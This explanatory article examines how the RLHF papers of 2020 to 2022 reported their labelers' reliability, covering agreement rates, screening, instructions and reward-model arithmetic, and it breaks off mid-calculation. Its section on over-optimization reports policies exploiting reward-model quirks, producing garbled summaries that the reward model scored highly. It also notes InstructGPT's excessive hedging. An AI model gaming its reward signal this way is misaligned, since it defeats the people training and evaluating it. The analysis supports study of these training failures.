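# How the RLHF papers of 2020 to 2022 described the reliability of their human labelers

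## What the labelers were asked to judge, and why their errors matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. After its first round of training, a language model continues text in the style of the web pages and books it learned from, including the bad ones. Turning it into a summarizer or an assistant requires a way to measure how good an output is, and for most writing tasks nobody knows how to write a formula for that. Developers instead pay people to compare two or more outputs and pick the best, then train the model toward the kind of output they pick. The literature calls these people contractors, crowdworkers, annotators or labelers.

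Four papers set the pattern between 2020 and 2022, the first three from OpenAI and the last from Anthropic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to look things up in a web browser and write an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT to carry out many kinds of written requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant.

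All four teams relied on labelers' judgments both to train their models and for much of the evidence that the training had worked. A mistake in judging can therefore affect both the model and the test that ought to reveal the mistake.

### From a labeler's choice to a trained model

A team first collects comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt (such as a Reddit post or a question) and two outputs, and records which output is better. The team then trains a second language model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices by giving a numerical score to each output, given its prompt. Last, the team trains the policy, the model that does the writing. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO for all four teams) shifts the policy toward outputs with higher scores. A team can collect new comparisons and repeat the cycle,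 but within the last step the scores come from the reward model alone. Nakano and colleagues got their best results with a simpler method, drawing 64 answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score.

Everything a labeler contributes passes through the reward model, so its arithmetic deserves a closer look. For each comparison, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

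$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{preferred}) - r(x, \text{other})\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The σ term is the reward model's estimate of how likely the labeler was to choose the output they chose. It is 50% if the two outputs have equal scores and about 73% if the chosen output scores one point higher. Ouyang and colleagues, whose labelers ranked several outputs at once, averaged the same loss over every pair in the ranking.

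Stiennon and colleagues printed a comparison that split their labelers and shows what the formula leaves out. In the post, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was 14 and she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law. In Summary A, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all and doubts that her bridal party can get things done. In Summary B, she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers judged A inaccurate, because she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow to convey the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

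Suppose the reward model initially scores summary A at 0.2 and summary B at 1.0 (these scores are invented). Its probability for A is then σ(−0.8), or 31%. If a labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, which is high, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A is at 0.9 and B is at 0.3, the probability for A is 65% and the loss has dropped to 0.44. If the labeler had chosen B, the initial loss would have been only 0.37, and training would have widened B's lead. The loss depends on the post, the two summaries and the labeler's choice, but not on whether the chosen summary is accurate. The reward model therefore learns to prefer A whether or not A is accurate, and the policy then gets a higher score for writing summaries like it.

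The researchers picked this case out of ten disputed ones to illustrate a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it does not show how often labelers pass over an inaccuracy. The four who chose A did not clearly break the rules, because the instructions ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy. A reward model can therefore learn to favor a misstatement from labelers who followed their instructions.

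Random errors do less damage than errors that lean one way. If labelers make random mistakes and pick the worse of two summaries one time in five, the score gap that minimizes the average loss is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4 points, and the better summary still has the higher score. These mistakes add noise, which more data can make up for. But with the seven votes on the wedding post, the best-fitting gap is log(4/3), about 0.3 points in favor of the inaccurate summary, and a thousand more votes in the same proportion would only establish that gap more firmly.

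### Four tasks, four kinds of judgment

The teams used the word "comparison" for quite different tasks. They found their labelers on the freelancing site Upwork and Amazon's task marketplace Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and through the labeling companies Scale, Lionbridge and Surge AI.

| Paper | Task | Labelers | Comparisons | Form of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarize Reddit posts | Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge; no total given, 36 names in the acknowledgments | 64,832 | Which of two summaries is better, on a 9-point scale of confidence |
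| Nakano and colleagues | Answer questions after browsing the web | Upwork and Surge AI; 35 names in the acknowledgments | About 21,500, some 16,000 of them for training | One answer is better, worse or equally good overall |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Follow written instructions | About 40, from Upwork and Scale | Rankings for 33,000 prompts, 6 to 36 pairs in each | Rank 4 to 9 outputs from best to worst |
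| Bai and colleagues | Hold a helpful and harmless conversation | About 30 regular workers, half from Upwork and half from MTurk, plus a second MTurk group | About 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | The more helpful of two replies or, for harmlessness, the more harmful |

The papers' comparison counts are not directly comparable. A labeler who ranks nine outputs produces 36 pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues found those pairs so closely related that a reward model overfitted when they shuffled them together as separate judgments. The Anthropic totals combine three batches, which the team gathered with successively better models. For Anthropic's harmlessness data, labelers tried to provoke the assistant into bad behavior and marked the worse reply, so the other reply counts as the better one.

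The tasks also differ in what a labeler needs to catch a false statement. Everything a summary should contain is in the post, so Stiennon and colleagues fairly remarked that anyone can spot an inaccurate summary by reading the original. A chat assistant's reply about history or medicine has no original to check against, so the labeler has to know the answer, look it up, or judge the reply by how it sounds.

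### Three things "reliable" can mean

A labeler can be reliable in the sense of agreeing with other labelers. Researchers measure this with an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people prefer the same output. The rate shows whether the labels carry a common signal but not what that signal is, since two people with the same bad habit will also agree.

A labeler can also agree with the researchers who wrote the instructions. How much that agreement matters depends on who gets to define a good output. Stiennon and colleagues said they wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment, and they hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. By that standard, a labeler who disagreed with them was wrong. Bai and colleagues mostly let labelers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so a labeler who disagreed with a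 researcher might have made an error or just held a different opinion.

Finally, a labeler can be correct about the output, for example in judging that a summary matches the post or that the date in an answer is right. Agreement rates don't measure this, because a labeler and a researcher can both accept the same well-written but false statement, which then counts as agreement. Finding such cases requires checking the output against something other than the judges' impressions, such as the source text.

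### The 2019 experiment that went wrong

OpenAI had already seen these meanings diverge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks: continuing a passage from a novel in a happy tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Scale supplied the labelers. Each question asked them to pick the best of four outputs, so that they could compare more outputs for each long prompt they read. With four options, a labeler guessing at random would agree with another person 25% of the time, compared with 50% for two options.

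The two style tasks went well. With 5,000 comparisons for each, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untrained model's 88% of the time for tone and 86% for description. The problems began with the summaries, for which the team collected 60,000 labels.

Agreement was low. Two of the authors also answered 100 questions per task, and they picked the same option as each other 62% of the time for tone and 61% for Reddit summaries. An author and a labeler agreed 44% of the time for tone and 38% for summaries, while two labelers agreed 38% and 46% of the time. These figures come from the appendix. The body of the paper instead gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers. The appendix is probably right, since it lists all three kinds of pair together with margins of error. In either version, labelers agreed with the authors more often than chance would predict,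 but much less often than the authors agreed with each other.

These rates look worse than they are beside later ones, because judges choosing among four options agree by chance less often than judges choosing between two. One correction is to measure agreement as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement. For Reddit summaries, two authors covered 48% of that distance, and an author and a labeler covered 17%. Stiennon and colleagues later reported 77% agreement between labelers and researchers on two-way choices, which is 54% of the distance. The improvement was real, but smaller than a jump from 38% to 77% suggests.

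In the appendix figures, labelers matched each other on summaries more often (46%) than they matched the authors (38%), while on tone they matched the authors more often. The labelers may have shared a standard for summaries that the authors did not hold, but the margins of error, two and five points, are wide enough for the gap to be chance.

The trained model's behavior also suggests this. It copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries whole from the post, and 98% of those in its news summaries whole from the article. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers", because they skipped greetings and other preamble and copied sentences from further in. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The only summaries they liked better came from a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

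The authors offered two readings. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labelers to penalize statements that did not appear in the source, and had said nothing about copying. Their check of 30 texts from each dataset supports this reading. The copying model made only supported statements in 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Labelers who rewarded copying were therefore often rewarding the more accurate summary.

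But that does not explain why the labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues admitted to a "mismatch" between the standard the labelers used and the one the researchers meant to teach the model. They reasoned that looking for copied sentences is quick, so labelers who mainly did that could work fast. The team was collecting labels while the policy trained, had little time to check them, and did not catch the habit. The researchers inferred this habit from the results and did not report watching labelers work or asking them how they chose.

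Later evidence supports the inference for Reddit and weakens it for news. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers much more closely, but these labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written reference summary. In 20 of the 143 judgments the researchers reviewed, labelers had favored the copied sentences by a wide margin. They had been right to do so, since 13 of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. On Reddit posts, though, copying the opening did poorly with the 2020 labelers, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred it to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The 2020 team had also filtered the Reddit data for quality and length, which may explain part of the reversal but hardly all of it.

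Ziegler and colleagues also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels had trained it, since a good result shows only that the model fits those people's judgments. Stiennon and colleagues quoted the "mismatch" passage to explain why they changed their procedure. They collected labels in large batches between training runs and worked closely with the labelers throughout.

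### When the labelers are right and the reward model is wrong

Better labels do not remove every source of error, because the policy never meets the labelers' judgment directly. It meets the reward model's estimate of that judgment. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far the estimate would stretch. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from the model that the policy started as, so that the policy maximizes

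$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how probable the output y is under the policy being trained with how probable it is under the starting model, and β sets how heavily the difference is penalized. The researchers varied β to produce a range of policies, from lightly to heavily optimized against one of their earlier reward models. They then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written reference summaries.

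Optimizing lightly against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model kept predicting better summaries while labelers liked them less, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with labelers' preferences. The team measured drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Its two main policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18. A policy at 250 summarized a man's wish to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and it summarized a broken fridge and a search for work in much the same style.

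The reward model made this error, not the labelers. The labelers recognized that the summaries were bad, and their low ratings showed the researchers the problem. The reward model had learned from a limited set of fairly ordinary summaries, and its scores meant little for text unlike anything in that set. It also made milder errors of the same kind. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two main reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

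Labelers can therefore detect over-optimization. Their own errors are much harder to catch by such methods, as a test by Bai and colleagues shows. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first while tracking its score on the second. The two scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the first reward model. Bai and colleagues cautioned that the two reward models might share failures, which the test would miss. A mistake that most labelers make is such a failure, because it appears in both halves of the data and a policy that exploits it raises both scores.

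## How the papers chose, trained and checked their labelers

Before training a model, a team hires labelers, tells them what to look for and checks their work. This is its best chance to catch a mistake that most labelers make. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues left most of this work to Scale. They supplied written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own, and collected the answers through Scale's system. The later OpenAI teams took much more control over who did the labeling, while Anthropic's team deliberately kept its controls light. All four teams described their measures in some detail, mostly in appendices, but tested few of them.

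### Hiring and screening

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some of these comparisons, they were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

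For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. Each comparison took about 10 minutes because labelers had to read two answers and their references, so the full set of 21,500 comparisons represents about 3,600 hours of work. The usual advice is to keep labeling tasks quick and repeatable, but the team saw no easy way to break this one into simpler pieces.

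InstructGPT's prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, and some touched on sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues built a screening test mainly around sensitivity. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because it was toxic, sexual or political, and ranked several outputs by quality. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers asked this last question to build a varied team, because they could not legally hire by demographic group. The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but these were "soft" and the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

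Three of the four criteria concerned sensitive content, and none directly measured whether a candidate could spot a false statement. Comparing candidates' rankings with the researchers' could reveal that skill, but only if the researchers had spotted the same false statement.

For Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues invited US-based MTurk workers who held the platform's "Masters" qualification. They had also tried workers from other countries or without the qualification, and spot-checks showed considerably worse data, but they did not study the difference systematically. They then reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations with the assistant were sophisticated and varied. Upwork hires went through similarly light vetting. The team banned a few people for very poor data but did not select anyone for agreement with the researchers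 or other labelers.

Bai and colleagues reasoned that people who write well and hold interesting conversations probably also judge replies well, and that writing is easier to assess than judgment. They called this a conjecture. It is plausible for tone and usefulness, but less so for facts, because someone can hold a lively conversation about black holes without being able to tell whether the answers are right.

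In early trials for *LongEval* (2023), a later study of how people judge long summaries, researchers tested how well workers from two platforms could detect errors planted in summaries. MTurk workers with the Masters qualification and approval ratings of at least 90% scored 62% on the task, which was a two-way choice. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%. The freelancers also agreed with each other far more, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 against 0.15 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

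This result casts doubt on Anthropic's data, since MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the comparisons that its regular workers made in a typical week. But the two groups in *LongEval* also differed in writing experience, and Anthropic had picked its regular MTurk workers partly for their writing. The result is evidence against relying on the Masters qualification and, if anything, lends some support to the conjecture that good writers make better judges.

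### What the instructions asked for

The instructions for comparing Reddit summaries listed six qualities in rough order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no firm rules for trading one quality against another. Labelers were supposed to learn that through practice and feedback, so part of the standard existed only in the researchers' responses to particular cases.

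Before seeing the post, labelers had to write down what they took each summary to mean, which Stiennon and colleagues called a "naive interpretation". Someone who has just read a post can easily fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing, so writing the interpretation first brought out ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed.

Nakano and colleagues used a video and a long document to instruct their labelers, who had to judge whether references supported an answer's claims but did not have to do their own research. For one evaluation, though, the team hired new labelers and gave them only short instructions. These labelers compared WebGPT's answers, with the references removed, to the most popular answers on Reddit. They rated accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and the team told them to use a search engine for any claim that was not obvious to them.

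The team gave labelers short instructions to learn what people would prefer without its detailed criteria, which might not match those of real users. It trusted this evaluation less than the one with full instructions, partly because short instructions make it harder to know why a labeler chose an answer. However, results obtained with detailed instructions apply mainly to people who share the researchers' criteria.

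InstructGPT's instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", and they changed during the project, including which of the three took priority. Ouyang and colleagues also told labelers to skip tasks that were very unclear and, generally, tasks for which they lacked the expertise. Some labelers used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak. The rule about expertise depends on labelers recognizing what they don't know, so it works better for a question in Hungarian or a page of code than for a confidently written paragraph about tax law, which a layperson can read easily and may feel qualified to judge.

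Instructions to labelers can also cause faults in a model. The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility (a willingness to admit uncertainty), and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. The model said there was no way to accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. If the researchers were right, labelers who rewarded such answers were following their instructions.

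Bai and colleagues gave their labelers basic instructions in a pop-up window, which for the helpfulness task linked to a longer page with worked examples. On that page, they warned that the assistant often made up facts, websites and statistics, asked labelers to check specific claims, and told them to be very careful not to reward anything false. In one example, a user wanted the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The researchers called "$317" a terrible response because the assistant had no way of knowing the price.

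In the body of the paper, however, the team wrote that it had not expected labelers to do much fact-checking. The pay did not encourage it either. MTurk workers earned a fee per task, which the team said gave them a reason to keep conversations quick. They therefore earned nothing extra for stopping to look something up, though the team did raise its rates for tasks that took longer. The summarization and WebGPT teams, by contrast, paid by the hour.

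### Checking the work

Most summary comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. This let Stiennon and colleagues measure how often labelers agreed, which they considered a crude measure of quality, and show labelers the cases on which they had differed. The researchers occasionally did comparisons themselves, and used these to work out how confident each labeler had to be, on the 9-point scale, for the labeler's choices to match theirs 80% of the time. They fired the labelers who performed worst.

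The researchers also watched for drift, a gradual change in the standards that labelers apply. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from a model trained on human examples and the human-written reference summaries. A change in labelers' standards would have changed how often they preferred the model's summaries, but that rate stayed about the same. The check could not detect a poor standard that labelers had held from the start.

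Filtering the labels generally made the reward model less accurate. The team tried training it without the low-confidence labels and found that these were less useful than the others but still worth including. Leaving out the workers who agreed least did not help either.

That makes sense if the weaker labelers' extra mistakes were mostly random. The experiment is good evidence that the noise was tolerable, but it isn't evidence that the labels were right, because accuracy here means predicting the labelers' choices on comparisons the model has not seen. A reward model that had learned the labelers' shared mistakes would also score well.

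Bai and colleagues excluded uncertain labels by dropping every comparison for which the labeler had expressed only the weakest available preference. They did not report results with those comparisons included.

The WebGPT researchers completed about 100 tasks that every labeler also had to do, and used them to track how well labelers agreed with the researchers and with each other. They also surveyed everyone who had finished at least 32 tasks, mainly about job satisfaction, and included a question about any shortcuts labelers had found for doing the task more quickly. This was a good question, since labelers in the 2019 experiment seem to have rewarded copying because it was quick to check. The researchers published the satisfaction ratings but not the answers about shortcuts.

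Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled only once, to save money. They acknowledged that labeling examples several times would have helped them find where people disagree. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed or strongly agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do, though people can find a task clear and still do it badly.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic explained why they did not use the standard checks. Researchers normally label a small "golden" set carefully, mix it into everyone's work and score people against it. That is difficult when labelers write their own side of each conversation, because no two people face the same questions. The team tried having labelers review each other's conversations instead. Choosing between replies was harder in more sophisticated conversations, so labelers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement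 scores. Scoring by agreement would have penalized them for raising those topics.

The team then tried rating people by how well they did as reviewers, but these ratings did not match its own spot-checks of their conversations, and it dropped the idea. The mismatch could also be evidence against the conjecture behind the whole selection process, that people who converse well also judge well. The ratings may have been too noisy to tell, but this was the closest thing to a test of the conjecture that the paper reports, and the result did not support it.

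Bai and colleagues pointed out that they got their results without sophisticated quality control. The models improved on several automatic benchmarks, which do not depend on the labelers. But much of the evidence that the assistant was helpful was that labelers preferred it, and better quality control would have been a check on those preferences.

### Who the labelers were

Three of the teams published the results of voluntary, anonymous surveys.

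| Group | Respondents | Women | Nationality or residence | Undergraduate degree or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | 62% | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 85% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 | 44% | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 89% |
| Bai and colleagues, regular workers | 28 | 46% | MTurk workers all in the United States | 71% |
| Bai and colleagues, second MTurk group | 115 | 52% | United States | 64% |

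Nakano and colleagues reported that their labelers were generally highly educated, usually with at least an undergraduate degree.

These figures matter most for judgments of value, such as whether a joke is offensive. Ouyang and colleagues stressed that their labelers did not represent the people who would use or be affected by the models. The figures help less with judgments of fact, because a degree in one subject is little help in checking an answer about another, and none of the published results show which subjects the labelers knew.

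How the work was divided among labelers may matter more than how they were chosen, trained or checked. Nakano and colleagues hired 10 people through Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, but five of the 56 provided about half the data, or roughly a tenth each. If one of those five favored long answers, about a tenth of the data would reflect that preference.

Some 20 people had produced most of Anthropic's data, a similar concentration, and each reply was normally judged only by the person having the conversation. Bai and colleagues took a light approach partly because they hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. That hope fits poorly with so few labelers and single judgments, because a crowd's judgment is reliable when many people make different mistakes that cancel out.

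### Choosing people who agree with the researchers

All three later OpenAI teams used agreement with the researchers to select or monitor labelers. Whether this also produces more accurate labels depends on how often the researchers are right and on whether labelers make the same mistakes. Suppose that one of two outputs contains a factual error, that the researchers pick the accurate one with probability p, and that a labeler does so with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

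$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the researchers are right 90% of the time. A labeler who is right 80% of the time will agree with them on 74% of comparisons, and one who is right 95% of the time will agree on 86%. Selecting for agreement favors the more accurate labeler whenever the researchers do better than chance.

Agreement with researchers can be a misleading measure of a labeler's accuracy when the two make the same mistakes. If the researchers are right 90% of the time, a labeler who is always right will agree with them 90% of the time, but one who makes all the same errors will agree 100% of the time and score higher. On a harder subject, where the researchers are right only 60% of the time, the perfect labeler would agree with them 60% of the time and fall below a 75% cutoff.

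The procedure deserves most trust for Reddit summaries, where the researchers were probably right most of the time because they had the post in front of them and discussed the hard cases. InstructGPT's prompts covered whatever customers asked about, and the researchers had no special expertise in most of those subjects. None of the teams measured how often its own researchers were right.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) used a two-step screening process to find MTurk workers who could reliably judge summaries. The chosen workers agreed strongly with each other and with workers from CloudResearch, another source of online labelers. On a subset of the data, however, they matched expert judgments less well than the team had expected, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that they needed further training in correctness. The study doesn't directly test OpenAI's procedures,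 because these workers stood out for agreeing with each other rather than with the researchers. But it does show that agreement among labelers didn't ensure correctness even in summarization, where errors are easiest to check.

InstructGPT's screening test may not have made labelers more consistent. The held-out labelers, who came from the same companies but never took the test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened labelers did. This makes the screening a weak reason to trust the labels in general, but it doesn't show that the test failed at its purpose, since the test was mostly about sensitive content.

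### The case for close contact

The OpenAI teams relied on talking with their labelers at least as much as on screening them. Stiennon and colleagues ran a chat room where labelers could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons, held office hours, and sometimes made video calls to talk through disagreements. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of labelers small, partly to stay in close touch with people who did the work full-time. Anthropic's team filtered its workers only lightly, but it talked to the regular ones every day on Slack and discussed hard cases there.

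The best argument for asking labelers to explain their choices is that researchers can learn the reasons behind them. In 2019 researchers had to guess why labelers liked copied sentences. In 2020 the labeling website had a space for explanations, which the researchers read when labelers again favored sentences copied from news articles. The explanations made sense, and without them the researchers might have mistaken a sound judgment for a repeat of the earlier error.

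The effect of contact with labelers on label quality is harder to determine, because OpenAI also changed the question format, the choice of posts and the timing of data collection between 2019 and 2020. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement. Collecting the summarization data with this much contact also took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own.

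Contact also makes labelers more alike, because once they have settled a hard case together in a chat room, or asked the researchers for a ruling, they will give the same answer next time whether or not it is correct. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were training InstructGPT partly on their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered the labelers' questions. A team may want that on matters of taste, but on matters of fact the most useful labeler is sometimes the one who tells the researchers they are wrong, and a labeler whose job depends on agreeing with them has some reason not to.

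## How often labelers agreed with researchers and with each other

In the three OpenAI projects, two judges preferred the same output in about three out of four comparisons. In Anthropic's project, researchers and labelers agreed in fewer than two out of three. All of these rates are higher than guessing would produce, so the judges in each project were responding to something in common.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and they emphasized different sides of this figure in different parts of their paper. They called it "quite high" when describing how they collected their data. Later, when discussing whose preferences InstructGPT had learned, they cited it to show that labelers "disagree with each other on many examples".

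| Paper | Judges | Agreement | Sample | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and labeler | 77 ± 2% | Pairs of summaries from one 1.3B model | Dropped |
| | Two researchers | 73 ± 4% | Same kind of pairs | Dropped |
| | Researcher and labeler | 73 ± 3% | Estimate for all the training comparisons | Dropped |
| | Two labelers | 72% | Training comparisons | Dropped |
| | Researcher and labeler | 73 ± 3% | Main evaluation, against human-written reference summaries | Dropped |
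| | Two labelers | 73 ± 2% | Main evaluation | Dropped |
| | Two labelers | 60.4 ± 5.9% | Pairs of summaries from the final 6.7B policy | Dropped |
| Nakano and colleagues | Researcher and labeler | 74% | About 100 shared comparisons | Neutral against non-neutral counts as half |
| | Two labelers | 73% | About 100 shared comparisons | Neutral against non-neutral counts as half |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training labelers | 72.6 ± 1.5% | Not stated | Not stated |
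| | Two held-out labelers | 77.3 ± 1.3% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and labeler | About 63% | About 320 test comparisons | Labelers' ties and weakest preferences already removed; no rule given for researchers |

The margins of error for the summarization work are one standard error, while those for InstructGPT are 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data. The other two teams gave no margins.

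### Where the figures come from

Stiennon and colleagues published by far the most detail. They calculated agreement from which summary each judge preferred, ignoring how confident the judge was and excluding comparisons on which either judge was indifferent. In their best-known result, researchers agreed with labelers 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. This result comes from pairs in which both summaries were written by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on human-written summaries but not on labelers' preferences. The team used these pairs because the researchers had labeled more of them than of any other kind.

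They wrote in their introduction that labelers agreed with researchers nearly as often as researchers agreed with each other. In these figures, labelers agreed with researchers slightly more often than that, but the margins of error are too wide to tell which rate was higher. The 77% also overstates agreement on the training data as a whole. When the team averaged over all its labelers, giving more weight to those who had done more comparisons, it estimated agreement at 73%.

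Some comparisons were much harder than others. The hardest kind was between two summaries from the same RLHF-trained policy with fairly random sampling, where the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time. The easiest was between a model's summary and a human-written reference summary, where the most proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest kind and about 80% on the easiest.

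Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed a comparison. Some of that rise must come from one researcher pointing out a detail that the other had missed, and some may come from one giving in to the other. Stiennon and colleagues attributed much of the noise in their data to difficult and subjective comparisons, and discussion could remove disagreements of either kind.

Labelers agreed with each other least on summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, at 60.4%. With a standard error of 5.9 points, the true rate could be close to guessing or as high as the rate for the training data. Lower agreement would make sense, because a policy that has learned to write good summaries produces pairs that are hard to tell apart. The agreement rate can't distinguish harmless disagreement over equally good summaries from disagreement over a subtle misstatement, which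 is the kind of error that remains after training. The training data included such pairs, with both summaries coming from the same, earlier RLHF-trained policy in about 8,700 of the 64,832 comparisons.

Nakano and colleagues found that labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time on WebGPT's shared set of about 100 comparisons. The researchers believed that references improved agreement, but they did not report a rate for answers without references.

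Ouyang and colleagues reported how often labelers agreed with each other, but not how often they agreed with researchers in the finished data. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the labelers who passed the screening test kept judging as the researchers would have.

Bai and colleagues calculated their labeler–researcher agreement rate afterwards, using about 320 comparisons from their held-out test data, and called it "poor" compared with the rates in the summarization and InstructGPT papers. They suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They did not publish a labeler–labeler rate, which would have helped to show whether labelers shared a standard that differed from the researchers' or had no common standard.

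### Why the rates cannot be ranked

InstructGPT's held-out labelers have the highest agreement rate listed here and Anthropic's labelers the lowest, but each rate depends partly on how the team treated ties.

WebGPT's labelers could mark two answers as equally good. If one judge did so and the other chose an answer, Nakano and colleagues counted the pair of judgments as half an agreement. Stiennon and colleagues would have left it out. Suppose two judges do 100 comparisons. On 70, both choose an answer, and they choose the same one 55 times. On the other 30, one judge chooses an answer and the other is neutral. The agreement rate for these same judgments is 55/70, or 79%, if the 30 are left out, and (55 + 15)/100, or 70%, if each of the 30 counts as half.

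Giving half credit for neutral answers lowers any agreement rate above 50%, so WebGPT's 74% would probably be higher by the summarization team's method. For example, if one judge had been neutral in 15% of cases, the rate among the remaining cases would be about 78%. Nakano and colleagues did not report how often labelers chose the neutral option, so the actual difference is unknown.

InstructGPT's interface encouraged labelers to mark outputs of similar quality as tied. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties when they trained the reward model but did not explain how they treated them when calculating agreement. Anthropic's team had already dropped the comparisons labelers were least sure about, so its 63% agreement would probably have been lower without that step.

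The difficulty of the comparisons matters at least as much. Agreement among the summarization researchers varied by about 15 points depending on the kind of pair, which is more than the 11-point gap between WebGPT's researcher–labeler rate and Anthropic's. Many of Anthropic's comparisons were probably hard in the same way, because both replies in each pair of its first batch came from the same model. That batch made up about 60% of the data from which the 320 examples came. Labelers can more easily choose between an untrained model's rambling reply and a good one.

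The teams also compared their rates loosely. Ouyang and colleagues compared agreement between their labelers with the 73% agreement between researchers on the summarization project. The 72% or 73% agreement between that project's labelers would have been a more comparable figure. The numbers are almost identical, but the comparison with researchers suggests that InstructGPT's labelers were as consistent as experts, even though those experts had been judging some of the more difficult pairs in a different task. The researchers' rate of 73 ± 4% also has a 95% interval of about 65% to 81%, so nearly any of the OpenAI rates would have looked similar to it. Bai and colleagues compared agreement between their researchers and labelers with InstructGPT's rates, which exist only for agreement between labelers.

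Given all this, the OpenAI rates are too close together to show that one team's labelers were better than another's. Anthropic's rate is low enough that a real difference is likely, though its size is unknown. Anthropic's labelers also had lighter instructions and could define "helpful" for themselves, which makes a real difference more likely.

### How much error the rates imply

An agreement rate of 72% does not mean that labelers were right 72% of the time. The model used earlier for a researcher and a labeler who make independent mistakes shows how the two are related. If every judge finds the right answer with probability a, two judges agree with probability

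$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Setting this equal to 0.72 gives a ≈ 0.83, so each judge would be wrong about one time in six. Two such judges would disagree more often than either is wrong, because a mistake by either one usually produces a disagreement.

The model can be tested, because it predicts what should happen when people vote. A majority of three judges is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

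$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) \approx 0.92$$

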